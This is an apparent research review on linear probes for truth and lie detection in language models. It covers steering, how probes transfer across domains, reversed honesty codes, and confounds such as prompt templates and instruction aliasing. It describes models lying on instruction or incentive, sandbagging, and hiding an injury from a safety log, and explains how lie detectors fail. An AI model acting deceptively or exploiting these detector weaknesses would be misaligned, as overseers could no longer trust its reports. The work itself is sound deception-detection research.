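If a model uses a truth direction, moving its activations along that direction should change its answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each, they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and 7% less likely in the second. The effects roughly doubled on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and were minimal where it favoured the wrong one.

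These effects are small and hard to interpret without a comparison with random directions of equal length, like the one Zhang and Marin-Llobet made in their steering test. The test questions were also factual, which suits directions taken from factual data sets. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which came from data that included sycophancy. Ying and colleagues offer the inclusion of that data as an explanation. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

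How researchers extract a direction may matter as much as how general it is. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 13B while it labelled Spanish translations as true or false, using directions they had fitted to statements about cities and their negations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as real truths, or the reverse. The difference between the average true and false activations scored 0.85 and 0.97 in these two cases, while the weights of a logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, although both methods classified the translations about equally well. Iterative nullspace projection also yields decoder weights, so a weak or harmful effect in the later experiment is poor evidence that the model does not use a general truth signal.

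Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from non-factual texts that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It predicted truth poorly across their data sets but still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the steering test. In the translations, the true statement is usually also the more probable text.

### One shared direction or a sum of separate ones

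Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer does not disprove a general direction. Suppose that falsehood moves the activation by g + a₁ in the first domain, by g + a₂ in the second, and so on, where g is common to all domains, each a is specific to one domain, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. If g has length 1, each specific part has length 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a decoder fitted to one domain has an AUROC of 0.99 there but only 0.59 in another, even though the domains share g.

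But a jointly trained decoder can succeed even if no such direction exists. Suppose the example has no g, and falsehood moves the activation by 10 standard deviations along a separate direction in each of ten domains. A decoder that adds up the ten directions still separates true from false in every domain by 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, an AUROC of 0.99. The counting argument from the background section also applies, since ten domains have only 20 centres. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, likewise notes that a decoder fitted to honest and deceptive settings together can recover the truth without identifying a unique direction.

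The two possibilities make different predictions about a domain that the joint decoder has never seen. With the lengths used above, the AUROC there would be:

| Domains in training | With a shared part | Without a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

With more domains, the domain-specific parts average out and the shared part remains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained its joint decoder on examples from every domain, so the decoder's success can't distinguish between the columns.

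Azizian and colleagues trained decoders on six tasks and tested them on a seventh. These decoders did much worse than ones trained on the seventh task itself, as did the best weighted sum of six separately trained decoders. A decoder trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained decoders, which is what a sum of separate directions would produce. However, this evidence concerns the correctness of a model's answers, and six tasks may be too few to detect a weak shared part. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that training on more than 40 data sets gave robust transfer between tasks, which fits the column with a shared part.

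*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) offers weaker evidence that truth directions vary with the material. In a small Qwen model, the main direction of difference between true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.792 on one collection of facts, compared with 0.854 for a fully trained decoder. When that collection was mixed with another, the direction's AUROC was 0.638 and the decoder's was 0.841. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap to using one direction for mixed material, but the second collection might show the same gap on its own.

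The answer may differ between domains. For definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, decoders fitted to one kind work on the others without training on them, which is direct evidence of a shared component. For sycophantic lying, there is some evidence of a shared component in the base models, where the AUROC without any training on sycophancy was 0.74, but little in the chat models. For inverted lying, joint success is even weaker evidence, because the decoder has to call a true statement honest after one prompt and dishonest after another, which no single direction for factual truth can do.

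Leaving out each domain in turn would be the most direct test. An easier one would be to reverse the labels in some of the ten domains and fit the joint decoder again. If a labeling and its complete reversal count as one, there are 512 possible labelings, and only one corresponds to honesty. If decoders for the other 511 did equally well, the joint decoder's success would show only that the model distinguishes the domains. For now, Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on data as diverse as possible, and they warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

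## Why a test of honesty can fail or reverse

The decoders in the previous section were meant to detect truth, but honesty depends on whether speakers believe what they assert. A person can honestly repeat a false rumour, or state a fact by accident while trying to lie. A practical stand-in for a language model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another one. Ying and colleagues used this stand-in to study sycophancy.

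For a single claim, such as "Lyon is in France", let belief b be +1 if the model believes the claim and −1 if it believes the opposite. Let assertion a be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. Honesty is the product h = a·b, which is +1 when belief and assertion agree.

| | Asserts the claim (a = +1) | Denies the claim (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes the claim (b = +1)** | honest | dishonest |
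| **Believes the opposite (b = −1)** | dishonest | honest |

The honest cases lie on one diagonal of the table, so honesty is the exclusive-or of belief and assertion. No linear decoder can read an exclusive-or from a purely factorized code, as the square in the background section showed. A linear decoder can therefore read honesty only if the layer also has a component that depends on the combination of belief and assertion.

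### One direction for each belief

The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose the average activation in each of the four cases is

x = b·u + a·v + a·b·w,

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions for belief, assertion and honesty. Among claims the model believes, the honest cases are the assertions, at u + v + w, and the dishonest cases are the denials, at u − v − w. Among claims it disbelieves, the honest cases are the denials, at −u − v + w, and the dishonest cases are the assertions, at −u + v − w. Subtracting dishonest from honest gives one coding direction for honesty per belief:

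2(w + v) when b = +1, and
2(w − v) when b = −1.

The cosine between them is

(|w|² − |v|²) / (|w|² + |v|²).

If |v| = 2 and |w| = 1, the cosine is −3/5 = −0.6. A decoder fitted on believed claims has weights w + v and a threshold of 0. On disbelieved claims, it scores honest denials at |w|² − |v|² = −3 and dishonest assertions at +3, so without noise it gets every held-out case wrong. Lying about a believed claim means denying it, so the decoder has mostly learned to detect denial. A decoder fitted on both believed and disbelieved claims can use w alone and get every case right.

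The table keeps |v| at 2 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Length of w | Cosine | Fitted on one belief, tested on the same one | Fitted on one belief, tested on the other | Fitted and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who tested only on the belief used for training would see almost no difference between the rows.

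The reversal depends more on the definition of honesty than on these particular lengths. The honest cases are assertions when the model believes the claim and denials when it disbelieves it. Honesty's coding direction is therefore the same as assertion's for believed claims and exactly opposite for disbelieved ones. This makes the parallelism score (PS) of honesty across beliefs equal to minus the PS of assertion across beliefs, regardless of where the four centres lie. A decoder for honesty therefore reverses more completely in layers that represent what the model asserts more consistently.

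If a researcher holds out assertions instead of beliefs, the same steps give a cosine of (|w|² − |u|²)/(|w|² + |u|²). When |u| = 0.5, this is +0.6, so a decoder for honesty would transfer from assertions to denials in the same layer where it reverses from one belief to the other. Many data sets don't allow either comparison because they present every statement as something the model asserts. In those data sets a is always +1, so honesty can't be told apart from belief.

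### Why the product might have a direction of its own

Where *w* comes from is an open question. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, considers experiments in which linear decoders could read exclusive-ors that seem useless to a language model. One example is whether a statement is true or contains the word "banana", but not both. Some participants suggest that such directions are by-products, because a network may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a decoder needs only a small systematic difference. Others suggest that some are useful, since judging a negated sentence requires combining a fact with the presence of "not".

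Several participants expect these product directions to be weaker than the directions of the basic features. If so, a decoder for a basic feature would still work when a second feature changes, even if its training data held that second feature constant. The decoder couldn't separate the basic feature from the product, but it would mostly learn the basic feature, which is stronger. However, if assertion is a basic feature and honesty is a product, the same weakness makes |w| smaller than |v|, which is the condition for reversal.

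### Negation has the same structure

Researchers have tested a closely related problem, the truth of negated statements. "The city of Lyon is not in France" is false because Lyon is in France and the sentence is negated. Truth is therefore the product of two variables: whether the city is in the country, and whether the sentence is affirmative.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fitted decoders to simple statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. He compared two base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, with versions that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. The table shows his measure of sensitivity, d′, converted to AUROC.

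| | OLMo 2 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder from simple statements, base model | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Same test after fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Base model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Own answers after fine-tuning | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In both base models, the decoder ranked false negated statements above true ones. Laubrock concludes that the direction encoded whether the city and country belong together, but not the negation. The OLMo base model's answers on the same statements were weakly correct, so a decoder can be reversed even when the model's answers are not.

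Decoders fitted to the negated statements were perfect in both base models. This does not show that the models had combined the fact with the negation, although Laubrock takes it as evidence that they had. Among negated statements, truth is the opposite of belonging together, so a decoder can succeed with w = 0 by learning a negative weight. A decoder needs the product only if it has to handle both affirmative and negated statements.

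After fine-tuning, the direction derived from simple statements ranked negated ones correctly. In terms of the calculation, the part of the truth code shared by both kinds of sentence had become larger than the part that reverses with negation. Laubrock traced much of the change in OLMo 2 to the statement itself. Copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement.

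Ying and colleagues credit the earlier paper *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) with using a two-dimensional truth subspace to explain why decoders fail on negated statements. One direction, g, separates true from false statements in general, and the other, f, changes sign with negation. The coding direction of truth is g + f for affirmative statements and g − f for negated ones, and the cosine between the two is (|g|² − |f|²)/(|g|² + |f|²), the same formula as for honesty. A decoder fitted only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of g and f, while one fitted on both kinds can isolate g.

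The balance between the two parts seems to differ from model to model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted decoders to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The decoders succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. This fits the idea that more capable models have a stronger code for the truth of the whole sentence, although "success" here meant only an AUROC above 0.5.

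A model can also have, and use, a direction for the product of two variables. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave two models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or is undetermined. When both sentences describe the same event, the right answer depends on the product of their signs, where an affirmative sentence is +1 and a negated one is −1. Honesty has a similar structure, with belief in place of the assumption.

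Doan and colleagues searched for a 64-dimensional part of the activation that carries the product. When they replaced that part at the last token of the claim with the corresponding part from another prompt, the answer changed as the product predicts in more than 99% of cases in both models, even in the worst control condition. The part they found using "did not" also worked for "never" and "failed to".

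The replacement did not work across a change of context. When it came from a prompt in which the assumption and claim described different events, it almost always reversed the answer, whichever value the product had. If the value was the same as in the original prompt, the answer should have stayed the same, but this happened in at most 13.5% of cases. When the assumption and claim describe the same event, the part also can't be distinguished from the model's decision between "true" and "false", as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. The task required the models to output the product, which strongly favors computing it, whereas a model in an ordinary conversation doesn't have to report whether it is being honest.

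### Reversals without a product

A decoder can score below chance even when the variable is not the product of two others. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports this for left and right, which were not such a product. A decoder fitted on the person's own position scored 0.73 on the chased prey and 0.32 on the ignored prey. A decoder fitted on the chased prey also reversed on the ignored prey, scoring 0.26. The researchers compare the maps for the person's own position and for the ignored prey to photographic negatives.

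A simpler possibility is that the neurons encode only the player's own position. The researchers computed the decoder's inputs by averaging the same neurons' firing rates according to where each prey was. Because the prey flee from the player, the ignored prey may often be on the opposite side of the screen. When it is on the left, the player would more often be on the right, and the decoder would predict "right". This would produce a score below 0.5 even if the neurons didn't encode the ignored prey's position. The 0.73 could also come from the player's position, because players stay close to the prey they chase. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out. A better test would use only moments when the positions are balanced.

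A language model's judgements can also reverse when the meaning of its cues changes. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some written by people and some by AI. When the model then judged authorship, its AUROC was about 0.94 on articles from a local newspaper and 0.84 on textbook summaries, but 0.34 on short chat messages, which is below the chance level of 0.5. The properties that distinguished AI-written news did not distinguish AI-written chats in the same way.

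Instructions can have a similar effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, using questions asked with no earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of inverted answers. On new science questions, false answers scored higher along the "factual" direction than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed as well. They suspect that the factual direction had encoded which answer the model was supposed to give. That answer again depends on the facts and the rule in force together.

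### How to test for a reversal

Researchers should report scores below chance as they are. They often flip any AUROC below 0.5, which turns 0.1 into 0.9 and makes a detector that is usually wrong look good. Averaging can also hide reversals, since scores of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5, the score expected from a decoder that had learned nothing. Counting scores above 0.5, as Bao and colleagues did, puts 0.05 and 0.49 in the same category.

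Laubrock points out that a general tendency to answer "false" can't explain an AUROC below chance, because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

It also helps to test in both directions, for example from believed to disbelieved claims and back. Let d₁ and d₂ be honesty's coding directions in the two settings. If each decoder's weights are the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations, both tests depend on the same dot product, d₁·d₂. With symmetric noise, both AUROCs must then fall on the same side of 0.5. If only one test reverses, that suggests something besides reversed coding directions, such as uneven noise. For example, the test from inverted lying to factual truth gave an AUROC of 0.28, while the opposite test gave about 0.55. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights also depend on the noise, so repeating both tests with differences of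 averages would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the fitting method.

The next step is to add a decoder fitted on all four combinations of belief and assertion, in equal numbers. Balance matters for simple decoders. If a share p of the training cases involve believed claims, half of them honest, the difference of averages is proportional to

w + (2p − 1)v.

This decoder is correct on disbelieved claims only if |w|² is larger than (2p − 1)|v|². If |v| = 2 and |w| = 1, p must be below 62.5%. At p = 70%, the decoder would be right about every believed claim and wrong about every disbelieved one, and its overall accuracy of 70% would look like moderate success.

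If the balanced decoder succeeds while the ones fitted on a single belief reverse, the layer contains a direction for honesty that the narrower training missed. If the balanced decoder is at chance, a linear detector at that layer can't work, however much data it has. A decoder may also succeed on meaningless products, so as a baseline, a researcher could fit the same kind of decoder to the product of belief and some irrelevant property of the wording. If this baseline decoder did as well as the one for honesty, there would be little reason to think the model represents honesty in any special way.

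Training on every condition protects only against changes the researcher has thought of. When Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the training data, they got a steadier direction. It still worked for general science questions after a long role-play about the model's consciousness, but it reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). In a role-play about chakras, it also reversed for answers related to the conversation.

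Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found a different limit. They trained decoders on statements that included negated ones, and the decoders transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie. But both these decoders and the classifier of Bürger and colleagues did poorly when more conversation followed the lie. Ending every conversation with a fixed request to consider whether it contained lies improved the decoders considerably.

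### What would show the calculation is wrong

A researcher can test the predicted reversal in any particular language model by using claims that the model believes and claims that it disbelieves, each in an asserted and a denied version, with wording and topic matched. The average activations for these four conditions determine u, v and w. Any four points fit the equation once it includes a common offset, so a good fit is not evidence for the equation. The researcher can instead test whether the three directions are perpendicular, as assumed, and whether w is shorter than v, as predicted.

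The researcher should estimate the lengths of v and w from two separate sets of texts, as in Sandhaeger and Siegel's correction for noise. If |w| is clearly larger than |v|, a decoder for honesty should transfer between beliefs, and the example with |v| = 2 and |w| = 1 does not describe that model. The researcher should then repeat the measurement on other topics, because w could be long in every topic but point in a different direction in each.

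The prediction might fail because the model encodes the truth of each sentence as worded, instead of keeping the claim and its denial separate. The honest denial of a false claim is a true sentence, so a decoder for the truth of sentences would detect it without any product of belief and assertion. The fine-tuned models in Laubrock's experiment seem closer to encoding sentences this way than the base models.

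Deliberate lying may be another exception. A model instructed to deceive can work out what to say from its belief and the instruction. Honesty then comes first, and assertion is the product of belief and honesty (a = b·h). The direction for honesty could then be the longer one, and a decoder would transfer between beliefs. But the decoder might be detecting the instruction rather than honesty, in which case it would miss a lie that the model was not instructed to tell. A researcher could check this by testing the decoder on honest replies that follow an instruction to deceive and on dishonest replies that follow no such instruction.

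The calculation also assumes that the model believes the claim is either true or false. If it has no belief, b and the product are both 0, and the reply is neither honest nor dishonest. The equation for x then reduces to a·v, but a decoder with weights w + v would still classify every assertion as honest and every denial as a lie. A test set for honesty should therefore include claims the model has no settled answer on, to check whether the decoder's scores move towards the threshold.

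## Lie detectors that transfer between topics

A decoder that detects lies about history after training only on lies about geography can't be relying on geography, but it may still be relying on something other than lying. Holding out a condition only tests whether the decoder needs the features that change between training and test. If another feature, such as a phrase in the prompt, accompanies the lies in both sets, the decoder can transfer perfectly by detecting that feature.

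### One kind of lie about three subjects

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether lie detection transfers between subjects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The model answered questions on 12 facts each from geography, science and history, such as capitals, chemical symbols and dates. It answered each question once honestly and once with a lie. Nyoma fitted a logistic regression on one subject at a time, using the last token's activation about 70% of the way through the layers. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six pairings of a training subject with a different test subject.

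The honest prompts were short, direct questions. The prompts for lies opened with "Let's play a fiction game" and had the model play a character in a story where the true answer was wrong. A decoder could therefore separate lies from honest answers on every topic by detecting the fiction game. Nyoma warns of this and suggests a stricter test that trains the decoder on lies obtained one way and tests it on lies obtained another way.

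A small calculation shows how complete the confusion can be. Suppose the game's template moves the activation by t in every subject, while lying moves it by ℓ₁ in geography and ℓ₂ in history. Suppose also that these three vectors are perpendicular, with lengths 5, 1 and 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In geography, subtracting the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies gives a decoder with weights t + ℓ₁.

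| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| History, only the lies use the template | 1.00 |
| History, lies and honest answers both use it | 0.50 |
| Geography, lies and honest answers both use it | 0.56 |

The decoder transfers perfectly in the top row, even though the codes for lying in the two subjects have nothing in common. Nyoma's test matches that row because it had no honest answers inside the fiction game.

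Jayabahu calls this problem *perfect aliasing*, when two labels agree on every training example, so the data don't show which one the decoder learned. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A decoder for the bit trained only on allies scored 0.006 with rivals, where the two labels are opposites. One trained on both roles scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples. The test with rivals revealed the aliasing because the labels differ there. In the fiction game, the labels agree in the test as well as in training, so the same flaw produces a perfect score.

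Nyoma also ran a version of the stricter test with a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. To compare models with different numbers of units, Nyoma replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the activations from 48 fixed prompts. Decoders trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. Nyoma concludes that the signal is not an artifact of the template. The result rules out reliance on the exact wording, but a decoder could still be detecting the instruction to say something false, which both games include.

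Length is another shared feature, because the prompts for lies were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Decoders trained on English lies still scored 1.000 in four other languages, but transfer from Qwen to another model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. If only the honest prompts contain filler, though, a decoder can use the filler to recognize them, so it would be better to write honest and deceptive prompts of equal length from the start.

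The steering results also point towards the template. Adding the average difference between lies and honest answers to the model's activations never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts. At high strengths it produced incoherent, story-like text, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Nyoma interprets this to mean that the direction can be read but not used for control. One would also expect this result if much of the direction represented "we are in a fiction game".

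### Two models and two sets of questions

Fine-tuning can produce false answers without any special prompt. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" but does not claim that the version trained on wrong answers retains knowledge of the right ones, so its errors may not be lies.

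Zolfaghari fitted decoders to distinguish the two versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on school and college questions from the MMLU benchmark. The AUROC on MMLU was at least 0.993 for four of the models and 0.913 for the smallest, Pythia-1.4B.

The same pair of models answered both sets of questions, with one version supplying all the honest examples and the other all the dishonest ones. To see how much this matters, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. Decoders could distinguish these with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Decoders would therefore score near-perfectly at telling apart any two fine-tuned versions.

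Zolfaghari argues that this "fingerprint" is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the average cosines between the two directions were below 0.05. But the fingerprint came from a different pair of models, and the accidental differences between those control versions may not resemble the ones between the honest and dishonest versions. A better control would be to train several honest and several dishonest versions from different random starts, then test the decoder on a pair left out of its training, where it could succeed only by using what the dishonest versions have in common.

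When Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording, but this is hard to reconcile with near-perfect transfer to MMLU, whose questions are worded even more differently. A difference between the models used may explain both results. The original computing environment had been lost, and the models in the rewording test may have been trained with different settings. If the decoder was trained on the original pair of models but tested on activations from a new pair, it could have failed because it had learned features specific to the original pair.

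### The same prompt before truths and lies

The direct way to remove a cue in the prompt is to put the same prompt before both honest and false replies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the easier test, honest replies followed "You are a helpful assistant" and false ones followed the persona's prompt. In the harder test, they inserted both replies after the persona's prompt.

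Another test was whether detectors confuse truth with obedience. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector has to rate "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for five of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the detector was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
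|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same true facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

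The two detectors that fell below chance in the harder test were trained on data in which an instruction revealed the label. The bottom row is von Klinski and colleagues' own detector. Its training data included correct answers that went against an order, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The persona result is better evidence, because the detector was not trained on personas.

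Small changes to the wording of the question would not have exposed these failures. The "Did you lie?" detector comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), which also trained versions with two other wordings. Those versions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the original.

Another way to remove the cue is to study lies that the model tells without instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared two kinds of lie in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed set, the prompt tells the model to answer honestly or deceptively. In the incentivized set, every prompt gives the model a reason to lie. For example, one prompt has the model compile a factory's safety log, where reporting that a faulty machine guard injured a worker will bring heavy fines. Another model then judges whether the reply was honest.

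Decoders trained on incentivized lies detected instructed lies with an AUROC of 0.999. Decoders trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on incentivized lies with the best combination of token positions, compared with 0.981 for decoders trained on incentivized lies. Luikham suggests that incentivized lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels discourage decoders from relying on details of the setting. Aliasing is a simpler explanation. A decoder trained on instructed lies can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie, and the incentivized set has no such instruction. Decoders trained on that set therefore couldn't learn this shortcut, and they scored only 0.604 at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied.

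### Choosing components that transfer

If an ordinary decoder mixes a general signal with cues from its training set, restricting the directions it can use might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained decoders on 231 replies from role-play scenarios with an opportunity to lie, then tested the decoders on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms, and on two sets about a trader who has used inside information. The trader writes a report in one set and answers a direct question in the other.

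They computed the *principal components* of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. They then chose a subset in one of two ways:

- A greedy search added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the target set, and stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The decoder's weights still came from role-play data alone.
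- A language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest scores on each component and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast and rated how well it would transfer to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs. This method used no target data.

| Decoder | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
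| Role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target set | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the trader's report, the language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the greedy search, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. On the direct question, the baseline was already 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The greedy search is an upper limit rather than a usable method. It uses the target's answers to pick 14 of 100 components, which is a form of training on the target even when the final score comes from separate examples.

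The decoder may have transferred because it detects denial. Several of the chosen components with the top rating are described as contrasting denying or deflecting with admitting or giving details. The trader has used inside information, so an honest answer admits it and a lie denies or hides it. A detector of denial would do well here, but less well on sandbagging, where the model lies by giving poor answers. Testing the decoder on innocent traders, whose denials are honest, would show whether it detects more than denial.

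Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, took their directions from data outside the training set. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Each character, along with a default assistant, answered ten questions about what to disclose. They averaged the activations to get one point per character and used the principal components of these points as directions. They then projected other data sets onto the top three components and trained decoders on the resulting three numbers. They built similar directions for sycophancy from characters such as a flatterer and a critic.

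Mahadik and Skapars trained and tested decoders on five deception and five sycophancy data sets. They compared decoders on the persona directions with decoders on the full activations, on a random direction, and on principal components of the training set. The persona directions improved transfer for most pairs of data sets, especially where the full activations had transferred poorly, but some pairs that already worked well got worse. The paper reports the sizes of the gains only in charts. Many individual gains are uncertain because all five sycophancy sets have 40 test examples or fewer. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09.

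The researchers built the persona directions without labels from the target sets. But they tried several families of characters, and if they used transfer scores to choose among them, the gains are somewhat too high. The model was also instructed to play each character, so the directions may partly encode the assigned role. This is less of a problem than in the fiction game because the test data use different prompts.

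### A design that crosses the factors

An experiment can avoid most of these ambiguities by including every combination of the factors that might explain a decoder's success. The following design has four factors.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Reply | honest, lie |
| Topic | geography, medicine, finance, history |
| Prompt format | single question, long conversation, form to fill in |
| Source of the lie | instruction, incentive, user's opinion |

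This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 72 conditions. With 50 replies per condition, that makes 3,600 replies. Before writing the prompts, the researcher has to establish what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral trials. In each condition, half the replies should assert a claim and half should deny one, so that a detector that picks up only denial scores at chance.

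The honest replies are the hardest to obtain, because they need to follow the same kinds of prompt as the lies:

- *Instruction.* Half the prompts tell the model to lie and half tell it to be honest. The researcher inserts true and false replies after both, so neither the instruction nor obedience to it predicts the label.
- *Incentive.* Every prompt contains a reason to lie. The researcher samples many replies to each prompt and keeps the prompts that produced both an honest reply and a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled up to 16 times to get such pairs.
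- *User's opinion.* The user favours the model's own answer in half the prompts and a different answer in the other half, and the model agrees both times, as in the sycophancy set of Ying and colleagues.

An inserted lie shows how the model represents a false reply, which may differ from how it represents its own decision to lie. The researcher should therefore also test the decoder on lies that the model was instructed to tell and wrote itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed a related problem. They added ready-made replies to the data sets in which a model had written the replies, so that a detector could not use authorship as a clue.

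Which factor to hold out depends on the claim.

| Claim | Hold out | If the decoder transfers | If it stays at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code does not depend on topic | One topic | Lies about different topics share a code, at least for familiar formats and sources | The decoder learned something specific to its training topics |
| The code does not depend on the prompt's form | One format | The decoder does not need a particular template | It learned the layout or wording |
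| The code does not depend on why the model lies | One source | It detects something common to the three kinds of lie | It learned cues to the training sources, or the model uses separate codes |
| The code is general | One topic, one format and one source together | The shared code survives all three changes at once | Compare the single hold-outs to see which change matters |

To test the last claim, each split uses 24 conditions (2 × 3 × 2 × 2) for training and the two that combine the held-out topic, format and source for testing. The other 46 are left out because each has one or two of the held-out values. Averaging accuracy over all 36 splits gives the cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). The researcher should also report each split separately, because an average can hide reversals.

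A low transfer score has several possible causes, so each test also needs a comparison decoder trained on the held-out conditions. If the comparison decoder also fails, the layer may contain no readable signal, or the supposed lies may be sincere, as when a user's opinion persuades the model. If the comparison decoder reaches 0.98 and the transferred decoder reaches 0.75, the two settings probably share part of a code. A transfer score near 0 indicates a reversed code. Good accuracy in the training conditions doesn't predict how well a decoder will transfer. Jayabahu found two decoders that were both perfect on new ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

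Three formats are a small sample, and the wording of instructions can matter a lot. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used 34 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions that varied only in framing, such as how they described the model's identity or role, and another 23 pairs that targeted specific types of deception or served as controls. According to Jayabahu, the choice of training pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the decoders' AUROC. Each format in the design should therefore have many wordings, and all versions of a question should stay on the same side of the split.

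The researcher should also train a classifier on the text alone. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, classifiers based on word counts were perfect on the original templates but at chance on rewritten ones. However, a keyword search scored 0.750 on the rewritten texts, compared with 0.594 for a decoder on the activations, so rewriting had not removed every verbal cue.

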